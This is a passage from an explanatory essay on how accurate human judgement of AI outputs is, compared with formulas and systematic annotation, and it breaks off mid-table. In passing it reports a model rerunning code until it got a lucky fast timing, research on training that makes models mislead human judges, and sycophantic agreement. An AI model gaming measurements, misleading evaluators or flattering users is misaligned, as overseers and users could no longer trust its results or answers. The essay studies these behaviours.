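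METR's independence was also limited. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and it let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive details but not block a review. Even without a veto, an outside reviewer depends on what the company shows it. METR saw only summaries, provided by Anthropic, of the conversations with the five employees.

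Anthropic also hadn't decided before the February survey how many "yes" answers would count against the model, so it judged what the results meant after seeing them. It did expect a model at the threshold to get many, from most or all parts of the company. In February, five of the 16 answers were "yes", but none remained "yes" after the follow-up. In April, five of 18 were "yes", which Anthropic also considered consistent with a model below the threshold. An outsider therefore can't tell how many "yes" answers would have changed the decision.

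## How accurate is experienced judgement?

OpenAI's testers and Anthropic's staff were experienced, but neither company has published a record of how often such people are right. Psychologists have been gathering records like that since the 1950s, in fields where a judgement can later be checked against the outcome, such as whether a parolee reoffends. They have usually compared professionals with simple formulas, and the professionals have seldom been more accurate.

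### Professionals against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who also practised as a therapist, set off this research with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals with statistical formulas at predicting the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them.

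Four decades later, Grove and Meehl described the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks over the facts of a case, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. Those facts can include an interviewer's ratings, so a mechanical prediction may still depend on what a person noticed.

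Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of 136 studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, made by formula, were about 10% more accurate on average than professionals' predictions. The formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas' advantage held however experienced the professionals were.

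One likely reason is that people are inconsistent. A doctor who reads the same file twice may give more weight to the family history the first time and to the blood test the second, whereas an equation weighs them the same way every time. METR's code maintainers had a similar problem when they rejected human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

We know the formulas were good because they predicted outcomes that were later recorded. Few teams have checked an LLM judge's win rate against anything that happened to their customers, so these studies don't show that every metric beats every reader. The studies also compared ways of combining information, not ways of gathering it. Somebody still had to notice that a patient seemed confused, just as somebody had to notice that the refund date had moved to the fourth paragraph. The research suggests that people are worse than an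 equation at deciding how much such an observation should count.

### The broken leg

Meehl also considered when someone should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and subject. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should override the formula, which doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

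A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula because anyone can confirm it and it leaves almost no doubt that the formula is wrong in that case. Anthropic's Marius Buleandra had a similar reason when he found that a fault in the test software had inflated a new model's lead. OpenAI's testers did not have such a reason when they felt that a model was slightly off.

People who are free to override a formula often do so for much weaker reasons. Every case has something unusual about it if you look closely, and it is easy to think of a reason why it might matter. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 out of 100 right, and two of its 20 mistakes are broken-leg cases. Someone who overrides only those two gets 82 right. If she also overrides ten other cases that merely look odd, and the formula was right about eight of them, she corrects two more mistakes but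 adds eight new ones. She ends up with 76 right, four fewer than the formula alone.

She may never find this out, either, because she will remember the broken legs, while many of her bad decisions will leave no trace. A manager who turns down an applicant against a formula's advice, for example, doesn't see how well that person would have done the job. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied companies that had started using a test to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. If those managers had mostly been acting on good private information, their hires should have stayed longer.

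Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the time when she disagrees with it. METR's maintainers met this standard, since on METR's assumptions about two thirds of their rejections of passing code were correct. When missing a fault does more harm than a false alarm, as it plausibly did for GPT-4o, rejecting what the formula passes can be worthwhile even if fewer than half of the rejections are correct.

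### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman is known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They set out to find where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, meaning that the clues a person can see are reliably connected to what happens next. The person also needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn these connections.

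Chess masters meet both conditions, while long-range political forecasters meet neither, even after decades of practice. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel sure of an intuition they have had no chance to test.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them.

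Spotting a factual error in a model's answer can meet both conditions. For example, a shop's refund policy sets a definite time limit, and a reader who suspects the model got it wrong can look it up and learn within a minute whether she was right. But she looks up only the statements she suspects, so she could become very good at telling which suspicions to pursue and still have little idea how many errors she misses.

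Tone is a mixed case. A reader notices at once when a reply gushes, and her colleagues will soon tell her if they disagree. But the team usually wants to know how the reply comes across to users, whose reactions she may rarely see. When one tester found a chatbot patronising, the people behind it had more practice reading its replies than she did, but they hadn't been hearing from anyone who reacted as she did. Someone with that kind of practice can become good at predicting what colleagues will dislike while still misjudging what customers will.

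Forecasting what a model could do with better tools meets neither condition. Each new model differs from the last, so old patterns may not hold, and forecasters learn whether they were right months later, if at all. An employee could make such forecasts for years and get less useful feedback than someone who checks refund dates for an afternoon. Two months after Anthropic's staff made such a forecast about Claude Opus 4.6, the company was assessing a much stronger model, and nobody had much reason to build the best possible tools for the old one.

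### Readers who recognise AI-written text

Human judgement has done very well in some experiments on AI and very badly in others, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain some of the difference.

The best result comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust…* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which tested how well readers can detect AI writing. The researchers hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explain why in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Readers who often used LLMs for their own writing did extremely well without special training. When five of them voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300. The majority vote was more accurate than most of the automatic detectors tested, even on articles that the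 researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised.

Someone who writes with ChatGPT every day reads a lot of its prose and always knows where it came from, so they get practice at recognising it. The readers' explanations show that they relied heavily on particular words. They also noticed subtler features that automatic detectors have trouble assessing.

The majority judgement of five readers is more reliable than the judgement of one. If each reader were right 93% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would still be wrong only about once in 300 cases. So the result doesn't show that a lone practitioner would be close to perfect, though she would probably be good.

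Readers had done far worse a few years earlier. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested whether untrained people could tell human-written stories, news articles and recipes from ones by GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The participants did no better than chance. The researchers then tried three quick kinds of training, such as showing people annotated examples, and the best raised accuracy only to 55%.

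Experience may not explain the whole improvement, because the texts changed too. Companies have trained newer chatbots to answer in a particular helpful manner, which may be easier to recognise than GPT-3's imitations of ordinary web pages. Hardly anyone used a language model every day in 2021, so nobody could have run the later experiment then. The comparison is consistent with the idea that practice matters, but does not prove it.

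Recognising who wrote an article is also a different task from judging its quality. The researchers already knew who wrote each article and could check the readers' answers, but a reader who thinks an assistant has become less helpful usually can't look up whether she is right. The readers had learned the habits of the models they used, so a new model with different habits might fool them for a while.

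### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's randomised trial, the source of its doubts about Anthropic's survey, gave the worst result for human judgement. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks. For each one, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, which usually meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

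Here is what the developers expected, what they believed afterwards, and what happened, for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the study | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The 95% interval for the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes, and even the lowest value is a slowdown. The developers were therefore wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, and doing the work barely changed their minds. Economists and machine learning experts were no more accurate, having forecast that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively.

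The developers knew their code extremely well, but they had much less practice at estimating how long a task would have taken if done another way. They could hardly have got that practice, because a developer does each task only once. Someone who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken her without it. The researchers could see the difference only by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and averaging over many of them.

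The trial tested early-2025 tools, which are long out of date. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both groups may have been faster with AI, but both intervals include no effect.

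METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then and that its own figures are too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even at $50 an hour, so some of the keenest users stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but AI only two. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

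METR calls the follow-up very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. It is also weak evidence about the developers' judgement, because they held back tasks on which they believed AI saved them time. They could have been right about those tasks, but the experiment could not test whether they were.

With the experiment in trouble, METR (2026) also ran a survey, published in May, in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

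In March 2025 the original trial was under way, and its developers were taking longer with AI. The survey asked other people about value, so it doesn't contradict the trial. But METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value, which makes the two results harder to reconcile. The survey answers were fairly consistent, but they would also be consistent if most people overestimated the effect by a similar amount. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been. If so, a survey can't show whether that knowledge corrected a bias or gave them a new one.

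### Researchers who disagree about what is worth doing

Deciding which research to pursue involves both close reading and forecasting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it with a partner, and could then revise their scores.

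Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study could not determine which were really better. Instead, it measured how often researchers outside that discussion agreed with one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
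| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's, and discussion didn't change that. Only the researchers who felt strongly confident after a discussion agreed with outsiders clearly more often than chance. Each figure for strong confidence comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the exact numbers are imprecise. Still, confidence seems to have become informative only after somebody challenged it, which partly supports Kahneman and Klein's warning.

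To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This time, a pair could include proposals written for different questions. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The study reports this as the estimated accuracy of human experts, but it measures how often researchers agree on pairs that one of them found easy. With 50% agreement expected by chance, 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, and the original 53% to 0.06.

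The recorded discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time would probably have resolved many of these cases. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Even researchers who fully understand a proposal may have no good way to settle those questions.

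The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. None of the others clearly beat chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

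These scores are a good reason not to use an LLM judge as a proxy for safety researchers' preferences. They don't show that the researchers choose better projects, because a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided that problem by scoring people and models on results. Each worked on a fixed research problem and chose experiments one at a time, learning from each result before choosing the next. When the researcher was a model, a separate coding agent wrote and ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't affect the outcome. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard by an estimated margin equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

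TasteVal and TASTE lead to opposite conclusions about whether models have good judgement, partly because their tasks differ. In TasteVal, the researcher is given a problem and gets feedback within hours, while in TASTE the task is to judge which problem is worth working on, with no feedback. Another reason is that TASTE can't give a model credit for being right when the researchers are wrong. TasteVal's result is mildly discouraging for human judgement, since a model beat the experts' best attempts even though they had quick feedback.

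### Noticing and forecasting

The same person may well describe a text and estimate its effects in one day, but the evidence supports people's descriptions much more strongly than their estimates. Frequent users of LLMs could see features of prose that most detectors missed, while skilled developers couldn't tell whether a tool was saving them time.

The distinction between reading and predicting isn't perfectly sharp. Readers misread things, as the safety researchers did, and people with the right feedback can learn to predict effects. For example, a maintainer who says that some code will cause trouble later has probably dealt with similar code before, which gives her forecast a basis that a guess about next year's AI models doesn't have.

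The colleague who read thirty refund answers made claims of both kinds. She said that the date had moved to the fourth paragraph, which anyone can confirm by opening the answers. She also thought the assistant had got worse for customers. She might be a good judge of that if she had spent a year answering their complaints, but she would mostly be guessing if she had only ever seen the prompt and the outputs. If she had also predicted that the company would lose 5% of its customers, there would be little reason to believe her, even with that experience.

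OpenAI's testers were probably right that GPT-4o's tone had changed, because they could see it in the replies. But they had no obvious way to have learned to forecast whether the change would harm users. Anthropic's staff likewise had better grounds for reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had rerun identical code until it got a fast time by chance than for estimating the odds that it could replace a colleague within three months.

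## How can reading examples mislead the reader?

A reader can describe thirty answers accurately and still be wrong about the thousands she hasn't read, because thirty may be too few or may be unusual. Her standards can shift as she reads, and a confident tone can discourage her from checking a claim. If she hopes the new version is better, she also has many small chances to favour it, and may do so without noticing.

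### What twenty outputs can show

Suppose the refund team reads 20 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the assistant gets a share p of its answers wrong, the chance of 20 good ones in a row is (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so at 95% confidence the team can rule out only failure rates above 14%. An assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong would pass this check about 12% of the time.

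| Outputs read without finding a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of outputs gives nearly the same answers. The calculation is valid only if the outputs are a random sample of what customers receive. If an engineer made up the 20 questions, a clean result shows only that the assistant can handle the kind of question she thinks of.

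Small samples are just as weak for comparing two models. Suppose a reader prefers the new model's answer in 12 of 20 pairs. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about half the time (p = 0.50). With 15 wins, p drops to 0.04, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a difference. But a reader who requires at least 15 wins has only a 13% chance of detecting a new model whose answers really are better in 60% of cases.

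One serious failure can still be reason enough to hold an assistant back. If one of the 20 answers sends a customer's money to a stranger, the team knows that the assistant can do this, but has learned very little about how often it does. With one failure in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 800 to one in four.

People easily mistake an example of what a model can do for evidence of what it usually does. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe earlier research in which people new to writing prompts rejected potentially good ones after a single failure, even though the software let them test systematically. In another study, developers and machine learning academics also seemed to generalise from a few outputs, even after setting up an automated test.

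### The examples people remember and share

The arithmetic above doesn't apply when somebody has picked the examples. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to write a video game in one attempt, and it succeeds 5% of the time. Fifty people get a working game, and they are the ones likely to post it online. Someone who scrolls through those fifty games can't tell whether the model succeeds 5% of the time or 95%. Failures spread in the same way if they are funny or alarming enough.

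Lampa's (2026) blog post *We need more science in the judgment of AI* also complains mainly about games written in one attempt. He points out that the training data contain a huge number of similar games, so a working one is weak evidence of how the model would cope with less familiar work. One of his examples of less familiar work is the programming language Zig, which models handle worse because they have seen less of it. He also describes researchers who were using models to translate biology software into Rust. The models got too many unusual cases wrong, so the researchers now have the models build a conventional program that does the translating.

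Lampa chose these examples himself, so his post has some of the weakness he complains about. The examples suggest that a model can do well in one area and badly in another, but they don't show how common the weak areas are or whether the newest models still struggle in them.

A single reader's memory can select examples in the same way. After a month of reading transcripts, she will probably remember the one where the model insulted a customer better than the forty where it was slightly too wordy. If asked what is wrong with the model, she may well say that it's rude. The type of error can also affect how accurate a model seems. Shankar and colleagues cite a study in which people judged equally accurate AI systems to be very different in accuracy, depending on whether the systems mostly raised false alarms or mostly missed things.

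### Standards that change during the reading

Even with a large random sample, the reader has to apply the same standard throughout, and criteria drift can prevent that. Shankar and colleagues came across and named this problem while testing a tool called EvalGen.

EvalGen helps people turn their opinions about outputs into automatic checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria, such as a word limit, and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, each a short program or a prompt for an LLM judge. While the candidates run, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

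The researchers judged a set of checks by its coverage, meaning the share of bad outputs that at least one check catches, and its false failure rate, the share of good outputs that at least one check wrongly fails. They combined the two into a single score:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes its criteria without human input. One task was to extract medical details from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing who the patients were. The other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. SPADE had the researchers' grades for every output, while EvalGen had only 16 per task.

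| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better, with fewer checks. SPADE included unnecessary checks, such as one for a neutral tone in the medical extracts, and tried to catch negative product descriptions by searching for phrases such as "never order". But the researchers supplied EvalGen's criteria, and two of them had graded all the outputs, so they may have known better than most users what to look for. Both systems also made many errors. On the medical task both missed two thirds of the bad outputs, and on the product task both rejected about two in five of the good ones.

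Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All nine built LLM products and had answered a post on Twitter. They started with a task in which GPT-3.5 was supposed to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, leaving out hashtags, though one participant switched to a different task. Six asked for suggested criteria immediately, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading outputs.

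Grading outputs changed the criteria of five of the nine practitioners. They added criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had a rule that everything the model extracted should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke the rule, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs where most of the items were proper nouns.

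The hashtag rule was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted it extracted without the hash symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it suited only the second. A third participant didn't realise there was anything to decide until seeing the outputs, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

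One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. So a reader whose judgement shifts while grading can either change her standard, which makes her early and late grades incomparable, or keep applying a standard she no longer believes in. The practitioners' ratings of how well the final checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

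Drift in the reader's standards can make a prompt seem to have improved when it hasn't. For example, two versions of a prompt might each produce 50 answers, of which 35 are flawless, ten have a small flaw and five are seriously wrong. The reader starts with the old version and fails every answer that isn't flawless, which is 30% of them. By the time she reaches the new version, she has decided that small flaws don't matter, so she fails only the seriously wrong answers, which are 10%. She reports that the failure rate has fallen by two thirds, although the two versions are equally good.

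But this drift in criteria is also partly why reading is useful. The participant who noticed the problem with hashtags had found a real gap in the instructions, which a test written beforehand would have missed. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers updating a marking scheme after seeing their students' common mistakes. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before looking at outputs.

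They also doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because people were adapting them to what the model did. That is a reasonable guess, but the study can't test it, because participants spent less than an hour on a task that most of them hadn't chosen. People who have read their own product's outputs for a year may well have firmer standards.

The reason a standard changed also matters. Deciding how to treat "#Nike" clarifies what the team wants, and the team would need to decide it whichever model it used. Going from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" is more suspicious, because the reader may have loosened the standard to match what the model could do. She may instead have realised that her original rule was too strict for any sensible purpose, and an outsider couldn't tell which had happened.

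### Confident wording hides errors

Readers notice tone without trying, but checking facts takes effort. A reader with many answers to read is therefore likely to let tone influence her judgement of whether the facts are right.

To measure this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others assertive. Crowd workers then marked factual errors, with permission to look things up on Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. These are the shares of outputs that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out cases where the model refused to answer:

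| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 outputs per row, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. Neither problem is likely to explain why the crowd workers marked errors in only about a tenth as many assertive outputs as the researchers did.

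Hosking and colleagues found that one flaw in an answer can lower people's ratings of its other qualities. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the question. Similarly, a practitioner who dislikes an answer's tone might judge it to be less accurate.

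Length has a similar effect to assertiveness. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", compared with 50% for guessing.

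More recent studies have found similar results. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers at 3.77 on average and of incorrect ones at 3.62, even though the answers came with some indication of how confident to be. Their trust fell sharply once they learned that an answer was wrong, so they cared about accuracy but hadn't been able to judge it. Medical answers may be even harder to judge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated inaccurate AI answers at least as highly as doctors' answers.

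Confident wording may make readers check a text less carefully even when it doesn't persuade them or increase their trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers had put a mistake into most of the explanations. Compared with a neutral tone, adding phrases like "without doubt" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly 40%, but it had no clear effect on how far readers agreed with the judgement or said they trusted the system.

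Some mistakes are also much easier to spot than others. Readers reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that skipped a necessary step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of explanations that had none. People who read transcripts can easily miss an omission because there is no incorrect text to notice. For example, a wrong deadline in an answer about refunds is easier to spot than a missing one.

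If confident wording hides errors, making models express doubt may help. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which an AI placed pieces that its human partner couldn't see. Given only the AI's usual message, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the message described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves, they accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

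The researchers could place the doubt accurately because they knew which moves were wrong. When they based it on the AI's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to it without making better decisions. A reader who trusts a model more because it sounds humble could be making the same mistake as one who trusts it because it sounds sure.

Agreeing with the user is another surface quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different instructions and tested whether it stuck to correct answers when a simulated user kept challenging them. It was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree almost no matter what. Nearly 400 people then each used one of these versions, or a mildly agreeable one, to discuss policy or get feedback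 on an email. They rated the most accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction.

Those people were mostly dealing with matters of opinion or style, so they weren't overlooking factual errors, and a person can reasonably prefer a pleasant assistant. The most flattering version also scored no better with them than the ordinary one. But a practitioner who judges a model by how a conversation felt could rate the more reliable model lower, as may have happened in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

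Nearly all of these studies used members of the public. Practitioners may do better, and METR's code maintainers caught faults that weren't obvious. Still, someone who knows software may be no better than a crowd worker at spotting a confidently stated mistake about medicine.

### Choosing what to count after seeing the results

A reader who has avoided all these errors still has to decide which prompts to try, when to stop and what counts as better. If she decides after seeing some results, she can, without lying, find support for almost anything she hopes is true.

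Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and a reader who expects it to be better compares them pair by pair. If she stops as soon as the new model is four wins ahead, and gives up after 20 pairs, she has a 38% chance of declaring it the winner. If she can also switch between three unrelated standards, such as accuracy, friendliness and brevity, and report whichever one favours the new model, her chance rises to about 77%. Real standards overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far too high. Each decision would seem sensible at the time, because stopping when the answer looks clear saves effort and friendliness does matter.

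Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how badly this can affect formal research in *False-Positive Psychology*. They simulated experiments with no real effect, so a standard test should have given a false positive 5% of the time. Letting the researcher choose between two related outcome measures raised that to 9.5%. When the researcher could also add participants after checking the results, drop one of the conditions, and decide whether to adjust for gender, 61% of the experiments produced a statistically significant result.

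They made the same point with real students, some of whom listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four". By choosing what to report, they obtained a statistically significant finding that the song had made the listeners almost a year and a half younger.

A practitioner has more freedom than those researchers did, because a vibe check has no fixed prompts, sample size or outcome measure, and usually nobody writes down what she tried and discarded. She can be biased even without the financial interest of a developer judging its own model, simply because she wants to be right about a prompt she spent all week on.

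Metrics don't protect a team from this. A team that tracks ten unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. If it reports only that metric, it has chosen its measure after seeing the results, just as the reader did who switched from accuracy to friendliness, although the number looks more objective.

Choices can also mislead when nobody made them to get a particular result. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a small model's answers to questions about long stories, before and after training it with a reward meant to imitate human approval. Training didn't make the model more accurate, but in one version of the experiment people's approval of its wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. The researchers presented this as a side effect of ordinary training.

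Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that during training the program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The original paper did not mention that the stories were cut short or that the reward model lacked them.

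When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent cheating disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The original paper's first author told them that the missing story followed an earlier study, so at least some of this was deliberate. The original experiment is still decent evidence that a persuasive wrong answer can fool people who have three minutes to judge it. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such answers, which readers of the paper had no way to know.

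In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond to misleading persuasion, the researchers gave up some of this freedom by writing down two hypotheses and a stopping rule before generating any data. They predicted that a model's stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. They also predicted that a signal from inside the model would forecast its mistakes better than its stated confidence did, but the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. They reported both failures and labelled nearly everything else in the paper as exploratory. Had they chosen their hypotheses after seeing the data, they could have presented the fall in confidence as a successful prediction.

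## How does it compare with systematic expert annotation?

People who run an annotation project settle most questions, including what counts as a fault, before they see any results. Machine translation is a good field for studying how well this works, because its researchers have run a large evaluation every year since 2006 and now publish the individual judgements.

### The steps of an annotation project

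In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in human and machine translations of news articles, from English into German and from Chinese into English.

The researchers started with about a page of guidelines. Annotators had to mark every error in a passage, up to five, and judge each passage in the context of its article. The researchers left some questions open, such as whether a German text should convert inches into centimetres, because they trusted the translators to decide.

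They recruited six translators for each language pair, all native speakers of the language they were reading and trained in this kind of marking. Less experienced annotators can practise on texts with known errors, so the team can see who misses them. Instructions make a difference even to professionals. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) gave translators clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a scale with a description of each score range. The translators marked 3.5 errors per passage, compared with 2.8 under the standard instructions. The average gap between two translators' scores for the same passage fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100.

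A pilot round comes next. Criteria drift is useful at this stage, because the team can still change the rules without spoiling any results. After their pilot, Freitag and colleagues added a category for passages so garbled that nobody could pick out individual errors.

In the main round, three translators marked each passage independently. They saw the documents and translations in random order and didn't know who or what had produced each translation. Each translator marked all ten versions of the same documents, so a harsh translator would affect every system's marks.

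The team then measures how closely the translators agree. On the Chinese articles, the harshest translator gave 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient. One of the translators reading German rarely used the category for awkward style, which a colleague used often.

Finally, systematic annotation needs a way to handle disagreements between annotators. Freitag and colleagues averaged the three scores. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) instead tested having professional translators review and revise an existing set of marks. A second pass can catch errors that the first one missed, but the second translator has seen the first one's marks, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

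### Marking and weighting errors

Freitag and colleagues used a scheme known as Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects. The translator highlights each error and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, and a neutral mark records a personal preference. Each error then earns penalty points:

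| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

Suppose a shop writes to a customer in German, "Sie erhalten Ihr Geld spätestens am 14. März zurück. Bitte schicken Sie den Artikel nicht zurück." This means that the customer will get the money back by 14 March at the latest and shouldn't return the item. Two systems translate it into English:

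- Translation A: "You will get your money back by 14 May at the latest. Please do not send the item back"
- Translation B: "You get at the latest on 14 March your money back. Please send the article not back."

| | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
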